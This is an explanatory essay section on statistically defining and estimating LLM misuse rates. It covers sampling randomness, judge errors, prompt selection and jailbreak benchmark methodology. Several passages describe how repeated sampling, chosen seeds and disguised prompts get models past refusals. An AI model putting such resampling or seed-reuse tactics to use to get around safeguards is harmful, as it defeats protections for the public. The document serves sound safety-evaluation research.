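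Philosophers disagree about what to call a probability of this kind. List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, argue that a system can have objective chances at a higher level of description even if its lower level is deterministic, and that these chances don't just measure ignorance. Lyon (2011), in *Deterministic probability*, holds that the probabilities in deterministic theories are a third, objective kind, distinct from both chances and degrees of belief. A tester does not have to choose between these views, because the share of harmful draws is the same under both.

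The objection matters in practice if an attacker can choose the seed. Someone who finds a seed that produces a harmful answer could reuse it or pass it on, and it would work every time as long as the rest of the system behaved identically. That attacker's success depends on whether any harmful seed exists and how long it takes to find one. Testers can also benefit from controlling the seed. Corvelo Benz and colleagues gave pairs of models the same random numbers on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and needed up to 75% fewer samples to compare them. Sharing the numbers changes which answers get compared with each other, but doesn't change either model's probability of giving each answer.

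### Temperature zero

Temperature raises every token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At *T* = 1 the network's probabilities are unchanged. At *T* = 0.5 the toy model opens with "yes" 1.2% of the time, and *p*(*x*) falls from 2% to about 0.03%. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. In that limit, the toy model always answers "no no", and *p*(*x*) is 0.

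In theory, then, each prompt's probability of a harmful answer at temperature zero is either 0 or 1. The probability is still well defined, and a misuse rate of 2% is still possible, but only as pattern B, where a few prompts always get a harmful answer.

A test at temperature zero can miss many requests that the same model sometimes answers harmfully at other settings. Angell and colleagues sent each of 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, once at temperature zero and 10,000 times at temperature 1. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests at temperature zero, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 attempts at temperature 1. For Olmo 3 7B, the model with the lowest figures, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

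Mistakes by the judge could inflate the larger numbers. If each prompt is sampled 10,000 times, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of safe prompts. But for most of the requests, the same judge found nothing harmful among 10,000 Olmo answers, so false alarms probably don't explain most of Llama's 74%. The two settings have different probabilities of a harmful answer, so a company should use the first figure only if it always serves its model at temperature zero.

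### How other people's requests change an answer

In practice, commercial models give varying answers even at temperature zero. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced this to the way servers handle many users at once. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240.

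Even when a model always picks the most likely token, the same prompt can get different answers. Thinking Machines Lab found that the main cause is variation in batch size. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how many other people are using the service. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the token probabilities. If two tokens are nearly tied for first place, the change can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Engineers often blame the graphics chips instead, because the parallel parts of a chip may finish in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same calculation on the same chip gives exactly the same result.

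The company asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels slowed the server. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of them and 26 seconds with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster system built on the same work.

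At temperature zero, server traffic can thus change the answer, as the seed does at higher temperatures. We can still define *p*(*x*) as the share of serving conditions that lead to a harmful answer, but we have to specify which conditions to include. A tester who sends requests one at a time to a quiet server may get a different value from users on a busy afternoon. The tester can solve this small reference class problem by stating the serving conditions as part of the configuration or by using kernels that remove the effect of traffic.

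Batch conditions seem to have a small effect on refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared three models' answers to the same prompts in different batch conditions at temperature zero. The models had 1 to 3 billion parameters. An automatic scorer's classification changed on 0.51% of the safety tests. Kadadekar read 63 of these apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Most of the others came from scoring errors, such as classifying a reworded refusal as something else. This lowered the estimate to about 0.16%.

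Kadadekar also reran 55 suspicious cases on a single type of server. The outcome changed in 22 cases with the standard software and in none with kernels unaffected by batch size. In a wider set of 15 models, the rate of changes measured by the scorer ranged from zero to 2.39%, and changes from compliance to refusal were about twice as common as the reverse. Only one person checked the apparent changes by hand, and none of the tests covered very large models. For those small models, at least, other users' requests rarely determine whether a harmful request succeeds.

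### How often refusals flip

Random sampling has a much larger effect. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts from two public collections. Each model answered every prompt with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 answers in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. A prompt "flips" if its answers don't all get the same label.

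With the temperature held at zero, an average of 7.8% of prompts flipped across the five seeds. At temperature 1 the average was 19.4%.

| Model | Prompts that flip at temperature 0 | Prompts that flip at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% |

Flips are expected whenever a prompt has a fixed probability of a harmful answer between 0 and 1, so what Larsen calls instability doesn't imply that these prompts have no definite probability. If a prompt draws a harmful answer 2% of the time, five answers will include both harmful and harmless ones in about 10% of tests. At 50%, they will do so in about 94% of tests. The flip rate also depends on the number of answers. When Larsen pooled all 20 answers per prompt from the four temperatures, 24.9% of prompts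 flipped.

The flips were concentrated in certain topics. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of 112 requests involving copyrighted text were highly unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed. The share was 22% for requests about hacking and zero for 15 requests about self-harm. A test's overall flip rate for harmful requests therefore depends heavily on how many of them involve copyrighted text.

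Larsen also tested how well one answer represents many. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the most common label among all 20 answers 92.5% of the time, but those 20 answers were generated at different temperatures. With five answers per prompt at a fixed temperature, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

These numbers overstate how well a single test estimates misuse. If a prompt draws a harmful answer 10% of the time, its most common label is a refusal, so a test that produces one refusal counts as correct. Yet a user who tries that prompt ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A single test cannot show that the underlying probability is 10%, because one answer to one prompt can only give a failure rate of 0 or 1, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out.

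### How much of the flipping comes from the judge

Some of Larsen's flips come from the judge, which is itself a language model and ran at a temperature of 1. Larsen checked this with prompts for which all five of a model's answers at temperature zero were character-for-character identical, so any difference between their labels must come from the judge. The judge gave inconsistent labels on one of 643 such prompts for Llama and nine of 154 for Qwen 2.5.

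The judge therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero, and may have caused many more. If its labels were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would produce about 51 flips among all 876 prompts, more than half of the 81. The same calculation for Llama gives only one or two flips out of about 45. These estimates are rough, because prompts that always draw identical answers may be easier to label than the rest. Larsen could not run the check for the other two models, so the 7.8% average mixes changes in the answers with an unknown amount of noise from the judge.

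The judge affects the results less at temperature 1, where contradictions at the same rate would explain about a quarter of Qwen 2.5's flips and hardly any of Llama's. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the answers from these two models and agreed with the first on 89.1% of them. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the share of prompts that flipped across all 20 settings fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating this difference as a measure of the judges' errors, because models are also most likely to vary on borderline answers.

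Three labels also allow more flips than two. Most published misuse rates classify each answer as either misuse or not, so a change from refusal to partial help may not count as a flip. The pooled flip rate for the four models falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. Under either rule, many prompts have a probability of a harmful answer strictly between 0 and 1.

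The definition of *p*(*x*) also covers a judge whose labels are random, if *h*(*y*) is the chance that the judge labels answer *y* as harmful. But *p*(*x*) then depends on the judge as well as the model. If the judge in the toy example also flagged 1% of the harmless answers, the measured probability would rise from 2% to almost 3% without any change in the model.

### Tasks in which the environment also acts

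Models increasingly work as agents, which use tools such as a web browser over many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe a run as an alternating sequence in which the model writes something, the environment responds, the model writes again, and so on. The probability of a whole run is then the product of two sets of factors:

P(run | *x*) = P(model's outputs, each given everything before it) × P(environment's responses, each given everything before it)

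As before, *p*(*x*) is the total probability of all the harmful runs. But the weights determine only the first set of factors, so *p*(*x*) depends on both the checkpoint and the environment. Suppose an agent tries to break into an account in 5% of runs, and the website blocks 60% of the attempts. If only a successful break-in counts as misuse, *p*(*x*) is 2%. With the same weights on a website without that protection, it would be 5%.

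Most evidence on how much agent runs vary comes from tests of ability, not misuse, but the statistics are the same. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on 500 programming tasks, using three models and two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). They repeated each test ten times. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst repetition, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agents then pursued different solutions.

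One of these agents solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt. If every task had that probability of success, five attempts would produce at least one success on 88% of tasks and five successes on only 0.5%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, so the probability varied widely between tasks. The agent solved some tasks on every attempt, some on none, and many on only some attempts. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly found that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time.

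Some of the variation comes from the environment. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists slow connections, request limits and unstable responses from outside services. But runs can still vary in a controlled environment. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, the researchers reset the software to the same state before each run, and one model's score on a single task still ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs.

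Testers can estimate the per-prompt probability for an agent task by repeating it, as they can for a chat prompt, provided they can restore the starting state. They often cannot do this on the live internet. If an agent sends a threatening email to a real person, that person may block the sender or call the police, and a second run would start from a different situation. Someone could still assign a probability to the first run by estimating how people would react, but they could not check it by repetition, just as an insurer cannot check its estimate for Sam that way.

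## How requests, attempts and grading define the rate

A published misuse rate covers many prompts, so to turn per-prompt probabilities into a rate, a tester has to decide which requests to include, how many attempts each one gets and which answers count as harmful. A checkpoint has no single misuse rate until someone makes these choices, because different choices give different rates for the same weights.

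Chouldechova and colleagues build these choices into what they call a probabilistic threat model. In computer security, a threat model describes what attackers want and can do. Theirs consists of a success criterion, which determines whether an answer to a request counts as harmful; a goal distribution, which weights each harmful request; and a set of conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can change. The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts at one request into a single success or failure. Together, the threat model and this rule determine the estimand. With one attempt per request, the estimand is the misuse rate defined earlier.

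The test only approximates this definition. It uses a list of prompts in place of the goal distribution and a judge in place of the success criterion, and either may be a poor substitute. The definition itself may also be bad. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who counts an answer as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that criterion without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

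### Which requests to include

Suppose a checkpoint never gives a harmful answer to an ordinary request. It gives harmful answers 1% of the time when someone asks plainly for something harmful, and 30% of the time when an attacker disguises the request. In a chat service's traffic, 99.9% of requests are ordinary, 0.09% are plainly harmful and 0.01% are disguised.

| Requests included | Calculation | Misuse rate |
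|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 0.0009 × 1% + 0.0001 × 30% | 0.0039% |
| Plainly harmful requests | 1% | 1% |
| All harmful requests, in the same ratio | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% | 3.9% |
| Disguised requests | 30% | 30% |

All four rates are correct, though the largest is nearly 8,000 times the smallest. Other weights could produce any rate from 0 to 30%. The rate for all traffic is low, at 3.9 harmful answers per 100,000 requests, but disguised requests account for 3 of those 3.9 even though they make up only one request in 10,000.

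This looks like the reference class problem, because the next message to reach the chat service belongs to many classes with different rates. It may be a harmful request or a disguised one, and we could also classify it by language, topic or time of day. On this view, declaring a class does not solve the problem. An insurer can say it sorts drivers by age and type of car, but a driver can still ask why those features matter and others don't.

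The opposing view is that the choice of requests is part of the question, so the tester only has to state it. The rates of 3.9% and 30% do not conflict because they are averages over different populations of requests, like a car's fuel consumption in the city and on the motorway.

The second view is right about the misuse rate as an average. The reference class problem returns when someone applies that average to a particular request they know something about, as when a safety officer applies 3.9% to a clearly disguised request. Unlike the insurer, the officer can find out how the model responds by testing that prompt.

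Stating which requests were used makes a misuse rate definite, but not necessarily useful. Anyone can cut the rate to a tenth without changing the model by adding nine ordinary requests for every harmful one. The choice of requests should therefore be justified by what the rate is for. A company that wants to predict how many harmful answers its service will give next month needs to test requests in the same mix as its traffic. If it wants to know how well the model resists determined attackers, the rate for disguised requests is more informative.

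Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar point about comparisons between types of harm. Suppose a model helps with more requests about adult content than about hate. If the weights come from real users' harmful requests, the difference describes how the model behaves in use. If someone wrote a list of prompts for each topic, the difference may only reflect that one list was harder than the other.

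### How testers choose their prompts

A test's list of prompts can depend on how other models behaved. The industry consortium MLCommons publishes a test of how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models. For each of 11 types of harm, they took the prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two models and kept the 75 that the most models had answered safely. Two people then picked 24 of the 75 for each type, preferring short, clear ones, which left 264 prompts.

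Eight open-weight models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of these prompts in plain form and 18.65% in disguised form. Both rates cover only prompts on which at least one in six of the screening models had already failed. An unfiltered list would also include prompts that nearly every model refuses, and would probably have produced lower rates. The researchers also chose the versions of each disguise that had worked best on three models during development. These choices suit a demanding test, but neither rate estimates how often the models comply with harmful requests from the public.

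Three of the five larger models gave unsafe answers less often to the disguised prompts than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be truly robust, may have failed to understand the disguised prompts, or may have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. Errors by the judge could also explain the result.

Lists of "harmful" prompts can also contain harmless questions. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts to represent 16 kinds of request that AI companies prohibit, and Llama 2 7B complied with 31% of them on the first attempt. In some categories, such as adult content, the models they tested complied with between 80% and 94% of prompts on the first attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found questions about how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work, which no reasonable policy would forbid a model to answer. They judged that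 complying with the ten prompts on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. Many of them only asked whether the model could do something.

Even a few harmless prompts can account for most of the measured misuse rate when the model rarely complies with harmful ones. Suppose a fifth of the prompts are harmless questions that the model always answers, and the judge counts every answer as misuse. If the model complies with 1% of the harmful prompts, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%.

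The wording around a request can also change the measured rate. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) sent the same 520 harmful requests to seven open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters. They added or removed a system prompt that urged caution, a standard instruction about the answer, and several kinds of attack. Even small changes could shift the results by more than chance would explain. A public list of requests therefore defines a rate only if the tester also gives the exact wording and the system prompt, and says whether the rate is for that list or for a wider population of prompts.

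### One attempt or many

Patterns A and B, from the beginning, both have a misuse rate of 2%, which pattern A spreads evenly over 100 prompts and pattern B concentrates in two. Now suppose that the tester sends each prompt 50 times and counts it as broken if any of the 50 answers is harmful. If *K* is the number of attempts, a prompt with probability *p* has this chance of being counted:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

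A stricter tester might count a prompt only if all of *K* answers are harmful, which happens with probability *p*ᴷ. The table gives the average over the prompts under each rule. Its last column applies the rules to the harmful requests in the traffic example, of which 90% have a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer and 10% have a 30% chance.

| Rule for counting a prompt | Pattern A | Pattern B | Harmful requests in the traffic example |
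|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, harmful | 2% | 2% | 3.9% |
| At least one harmful answer in 50 | 64% | 2% | 46% |
| Ten harmful answers in 10 | almost 0 | 2% | almost 0 |

As the number of attempts grows, the rate under the any-success rule approaches the share of prompts that have any chance of drawing a harmful answer. At temperatures above zero, a model gives every token at least a tiny probability. Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, nearly every prompt would draw a harmful answer from nearly any model after enough attempts. The rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

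Published comparisons sometimes test attacks under different rules. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of prompts against Llama 2 13B and an established one on 31%. The study collected 392 answers to each prompt for the new attack, eight under each of 49 settings. An automatic scorer picked the most harmful-looking answer, and the judge labelled that one. The established attack got a single answer per prompt. With 392 attempts, a prompt that draws a harmful answer only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one, so a large gap could appear even if the new attack were no better on a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three. They suggest that a fairer test would have given the established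 attack 392 attempts as well, since it already generates 500 versions of each prompt as it runs.

They then checked whether the settings themselves made Llama 2 more likely to comply. Higher temperatures barely changed the average for a single answer but sharply increased the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 answers. Llama 2 looked weak because its answers varied and the scoring rule counted any success.

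They also reran the 160 prompts of Chu and colleagues on Llama 2 7B without any attack. At a temperature of 2, at least one of 50 answers counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attacks, allowing each about 50 attempts per prompt. Their best attack reached 88% on this model, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that repeating a request works about as well as many elaborate attacks. Some of the 160 prompts were harmless, so we can't conclude from the 83% that Llama 2 will help with five in six harmful requests.

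The number of attempts per prompt can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model always complies with 10 of 100 prompts and never with the others, while a second model has a 2% chance of complying with each prompt on each attempt. With one attempt per prompt, the first model's expected rate is five times the second's. With six attempts, the second model complies at least once with about 11 prompts, while the first still complies with 10. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* reports a similar reversal between two sets of attack prompts tested on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The set with the lower success rate on one attempt had the higher rate by the fifteenth.

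Some researchers try many versions of an attack and report the one with the highest success rate across all prompts. If they choose that version using the same prompts they report results on, luck inflates the rate. For example, if 20 versions each had a true success rate of 2%, the best one would typically score about 5% on 100 prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used the label "Top-1" for this best-version rate, while another used it for a rate that takes the best version for each prompt separately. Readers could easily compare the two rates without noticing that they are different.

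### Requiring repeated success

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, propose the opposite of the any-success rule, counting a prompt as a successful attack only if all *k* verdicts are harmful. They argue that an attack that works once in ten attempts should not count the same as one that works every time, and that published success rates are too high because they include lucky results. As *k* grows, the rate computed from repeated answers approaches the share of prompts that always produce a harmful answer.

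When Monteuuis and colleagues tested five open-weight models, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. They conclude that the whole decline came from the judge giving inconsistent verdicts, rather than from models complying on one attempt and refusing on the next. When the judge ran at temperature zero, requiring ten harmful verdicts gave exactly the same rate as requiring one. If the models had written a new answer for every verdict, some prompts should have stopped counting as successes even with a perfectly consistent judge. In the most extreme case, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the rate for ten verdicts from 86% to 32%. Some of these effects were tested on only ten prompts, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

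The appropriate rule depends on the harm. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only one good answer, and if they can recognise it and retry easily, the any-success rule describes their chances. The single-attempt rate describes the chances of someone who asks once and gives up. Requiring repeated success better suits an attacker who needs a prompt to work reliably, for example to share it or build it into an automated system. This rule is a poor measure of what a persistent user could obtain, because it can make a model look safe when most prompts have a moderate chance of drawing a harmful answer.

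### What counts as a harmful answer

Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates earlier studies had reported for their attacks, partly because the studies defined success differently. Some count any answer that does not explicitly refuse, others require a real attempt to help, and others count only answers that achieve the harmful purpose. Suppose that among 1,000 answers, 60 do not refuse, 35 of those make a real attempt to help, and 20 of those attempts achieve the harmful purpose. The misuse rate is then 6%, 3.5% or 2%, depending on the definition, even if every judge applies its criterion perfectly.

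The MLCommons benchmark handles mixed answers by giving each one two separate scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. An answer that condemns fraud and then explains how to commit it would score low on acceptance and high on help. Separate rules for each type of harm then convert the two scores into a verdict, so MLCommons can change its threshold without having the answers scored again.

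The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. At least one of these judges must match the researchers' intended criterion poorly.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Once the criterion is fixed, we can calculate how a judge's errors affect the rate. Let *r* be the true share of harmful answers. The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Harmful answers that the judge catches make up TPR × *r* of all answers, and false alarms make up FPR × (1 − *r*), so

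observed rate = TPR × *r* + FPR × (1 − *r*)

Suppose the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.02, and the true rate of harmful answers is 1%. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are harmful and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The observed rate is 288 in 10,000, or about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers are harmless.

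Solving the formula for *r* gives

*r* = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) gives the true rate of 1%. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it requires the TPR to be higher than the FPR. If they are equal, the judge flags the same share of answers whatever the true rate is, so no formula can recover it. This can be a problem in practice, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language-model judges did only slightly better than chance on average on attack prompts.

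With the same judge, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still get an observed rate of 2%. A published misuse rate of 2% might therefore consist entirely of false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals

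FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

which is about 17% for this judge. Most of the misuse rates that companies publish for their newest models are well below that, so false alarms are likely to matter more than missed cases, unless the judge's FPR is very small.

To use the correction, a tester has to know the judge's error rates, which usually means having people label a sample of answers. That sample adds its own uncertainty. If people check *m*₀ harmless answers and *m*₁ harmful ones, and the judge labels *n* independent answers in the test, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

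[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *r*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

where *o* is the observed rate. With 10,000 test answers and 500 hand-labelled answers of each kind, the example gives a corrected rate of 1%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. The data are therefore compatible with any true rate from 0 to 2.4%. The uncertainty about the FPR accounts for about 93% of the variance, so even an unlimited number of test answers would barely narrow the margin. Checking 5,000 harmless answers instead of 500 would reduce it to about 0.6 points. Checking more harmful answers would hardly help. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first and using the results to decide how many of each kind to check.

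A judge that misses most failures, by contrast, makes the observed rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) covers failures in general, rather than misuse, by agents that carry out transactions, but the same formula applies. The judge there caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of failure that people found, and in one batch it flagged no failures. If a judge caught a fifth of all failures and never raised a false alarm, an observed rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 10%. An observed rate of zero could mean that the system is flawless or that the judge never flags anything. A reader cannot tell which without some answers that people have checked.

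### When the judge treats two models differently

If a judge had the same error rates for every model, its mistakes would distort each model's rate but usually keep the models in the right order. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the error rates differ. Two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is correct on 80% of the answers from each. For system A, it catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the observed rate is 46%. For system B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the observed rate is 60%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this, because it is the same for both systems.

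A judge can make more errors on one model's answers than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that two judges in an earlier study often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another study found lower attack success rates when models wrote longer answers. Extra text at the end seldom makes harmful instructions harmless, so the judge was probably missing more of the harm in long answers. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model and each set of attack prompts.

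Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model takes more work, but reusing one model's rates for another can distort the comparison. Suppose two checkpoints both have a true misuse rate of 1%, and the judge has an FPR of 2% for one and 3% for the other. Applying the first checkpoint's error rates to both gives corrected misuse rates of 1% and 2.1%, so the second appears to be about twice as high. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction magnifies any such mismatch because it divides by TPR − FPR. Fiedler tested this on exam questions, not misuse. In biology, one judge had a TPR − FPR of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's, where its performance was hard to distinguish from guessing. In the worse of the two subjects Fiedler examined closely, using a shared correction ranked the better model below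 the weaker one with high confidence.

A judge's error rates may also differ between the hand-labelled sample and the full test, even for the same models. When people checked the MLCommons judge, it had flagged 37.9% of the safe answers and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. These cannot be its error rates across the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe answers would give every model an observed rate of at least 37.9%, and the average for plain prompts was 11.08%. Putting these numbers into the correction gives a true rate of about minus 59%. The hand-labelled answers were probably harder to classify than most. Lee and colleagues show that the correction works even if the share of harmful answers differs between the sample and the test, but only if the judge's two error rates are the same in both.

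The choice of requests also affects how accurate a judge has to be. In the traffic example, 3.9 answers per 100,000 are harmful. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 2% would flag three or four of them, along with about 2,000 harmless answers. The observed rate would then be 2% instead of 0.0039%. People could remove the false alarms by reading every flagged answer, but they would still not find the harmful answers the judge missed. On disguised requests alone, where 30% of answers are harmful, the same judge would give an observed rate of 28.4%, close to the true rate without any correction.

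## How much uncertainty comes from prompts and seeds

A test that finds 20 harmful answers among 1,000 might have found 15 or 26 if the tester had run it again, even with a perfect judge. The model would have written different answers with other sampling seeds, and the tester might have picked other prompts. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. For a misuse rate, it depends on how much of the variation comes from the prompts and how much from the seeds.

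### The variance of a misuse rate

Suppose a tester draws *n* prompts at random from a population of harmful requests and collects *K* answers to each. If prompt *i* has a per-prompt probability of *p*ᵢ, the share of harmful answers among its *K* answers varies from test to test with variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*K*. The value of *p*ᵢ also depends on which prompt the tester happened to draw. Adding the two kinds of variation gives the variance of the share for one randomly drawn prompt:

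*B* + *W*/*K*

*B* is the between-prompt variance, which is the average squared gap between a prompt's probability and the misuse rate *r*. *W* is the average within-prompt variance, which is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). The estimated misuse rate is the average of *n* independent shares, so

variance of the estimated rate = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*)

and the standard error is the square root of this. Miller derives the same formula for test scores in general.

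When the judge labels each answer harmful or not harmful, *B* and *W* always add up to *r*(1 − *r*), because *B* is the average of *p*ᵢ² minus *r*², and *W* is *r* minus the average of *p*ᵢ². At a misuse rate of 2%, the total is 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. All of it is within prompts in Pattern A, where every prompt has a 2% probability of drawing a harmful answer, and between prompts in Pattern B, where two prompts always draw a harmful answer and the other 98 never do.

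A common shortcut is to treat the 1,000 answers as independent observations. The pooled standard error is then √(0.0196/1,000), or 0.44 percentage points, for both patterns. The table compares it with the correct values for 100 prompts with 10 answers each.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Between-prompt variance *B* | 0 | 0.0196 |
| Within-prompt variance *W* | 0.0196 | 0 |
| Pooled standard error | 0.44 points | 0.44 points |
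| Correct standard error for the population of prompts | 0.44 points | 1.4 points |
| Correct standard error for these 100 prompts only | 0.44 points | 0 |

In pattern B, the ten answers to a prompt always agree, so nine of them add nothing. The test therefore provides 100 independent observations of the population of prompts, and the standard error is √(0.0196/100), or 1.4 points. But if the claim is only about the 100 prompts on the list, there is no uncertainty, because every repetition of the test would find the same two weak prompts.

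The pooled variance is (*B* + *W*)/(*nK*). Whenever prompts differ in misuse rate and each gets several answers, this is too small for a claim about the population of prompts and too large for a claim about the fixed list, where the correct variance is *W*/(*nK*).

Testers can get the right standard error without knowing the pattern in advance. For the population, they reduce each prompt to its share of harmful answers, take the standard deviation of the *n* shares and divide by √*n*. In pattern B, the shares are two ones and 98 zeros, with a standard deviation of 0.14, which gives 1.4 points. In pattern A, most shares are 0 or 10%, the standard deviation is about 0.044, and the result is 0.44 points. For the fixed list, the standard error is

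(1/*n*) × √(Σ *s*ᵢ(1 − *s*ᵢ)/(*K* − 1))

where *s*ᵢ is the observed share for prompt *i*. This requires at least two answers per prompt, since a single answer contains no information about how much the answers to that prompt vary.

### Why more seeds cannot replace more prompts

Collecting more answers per prompt shrinks *W*/(*nK*) but leaves *B*/*n* unchanged. The harmful requests in the traffic example lie between the two patterns. Of these requests, 90% have a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer and 10% have a 30% chance, so the misuse rate is 3.9%, *B* is about 0.0076 and *W* is about 0.030.

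| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.94 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.03 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.89 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.87 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.61 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.19 points |

One answer to each of 1,000 prompts gives a smaller error than any number of answers to 100 prompts. A random list of 100 prompts will contain about 10 disguised requests, but 7 or 13 would not be unusual. Each extra disguised request raises the list's average by 0.29 points, so a typical deviation of three shifts it by 0.87 points. Collecting more answers to the same list measures its average more precisely but doesn't reduce this error, because the mix of prompts stays the same.

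If prompts cost nothing, the best way to estimate a population rate is therefore to sample one answer per prompt. But skilled people need time to write good harmful prompts, so a prompt costs more than an answer. If it costs *c* times as much, sampling about √(*cW*/*B*) answers per prompt gives the smallest error for a given budget. In the traffic example, that is about ten answers per prompt when a prompt costs 25 times as much as an answer.

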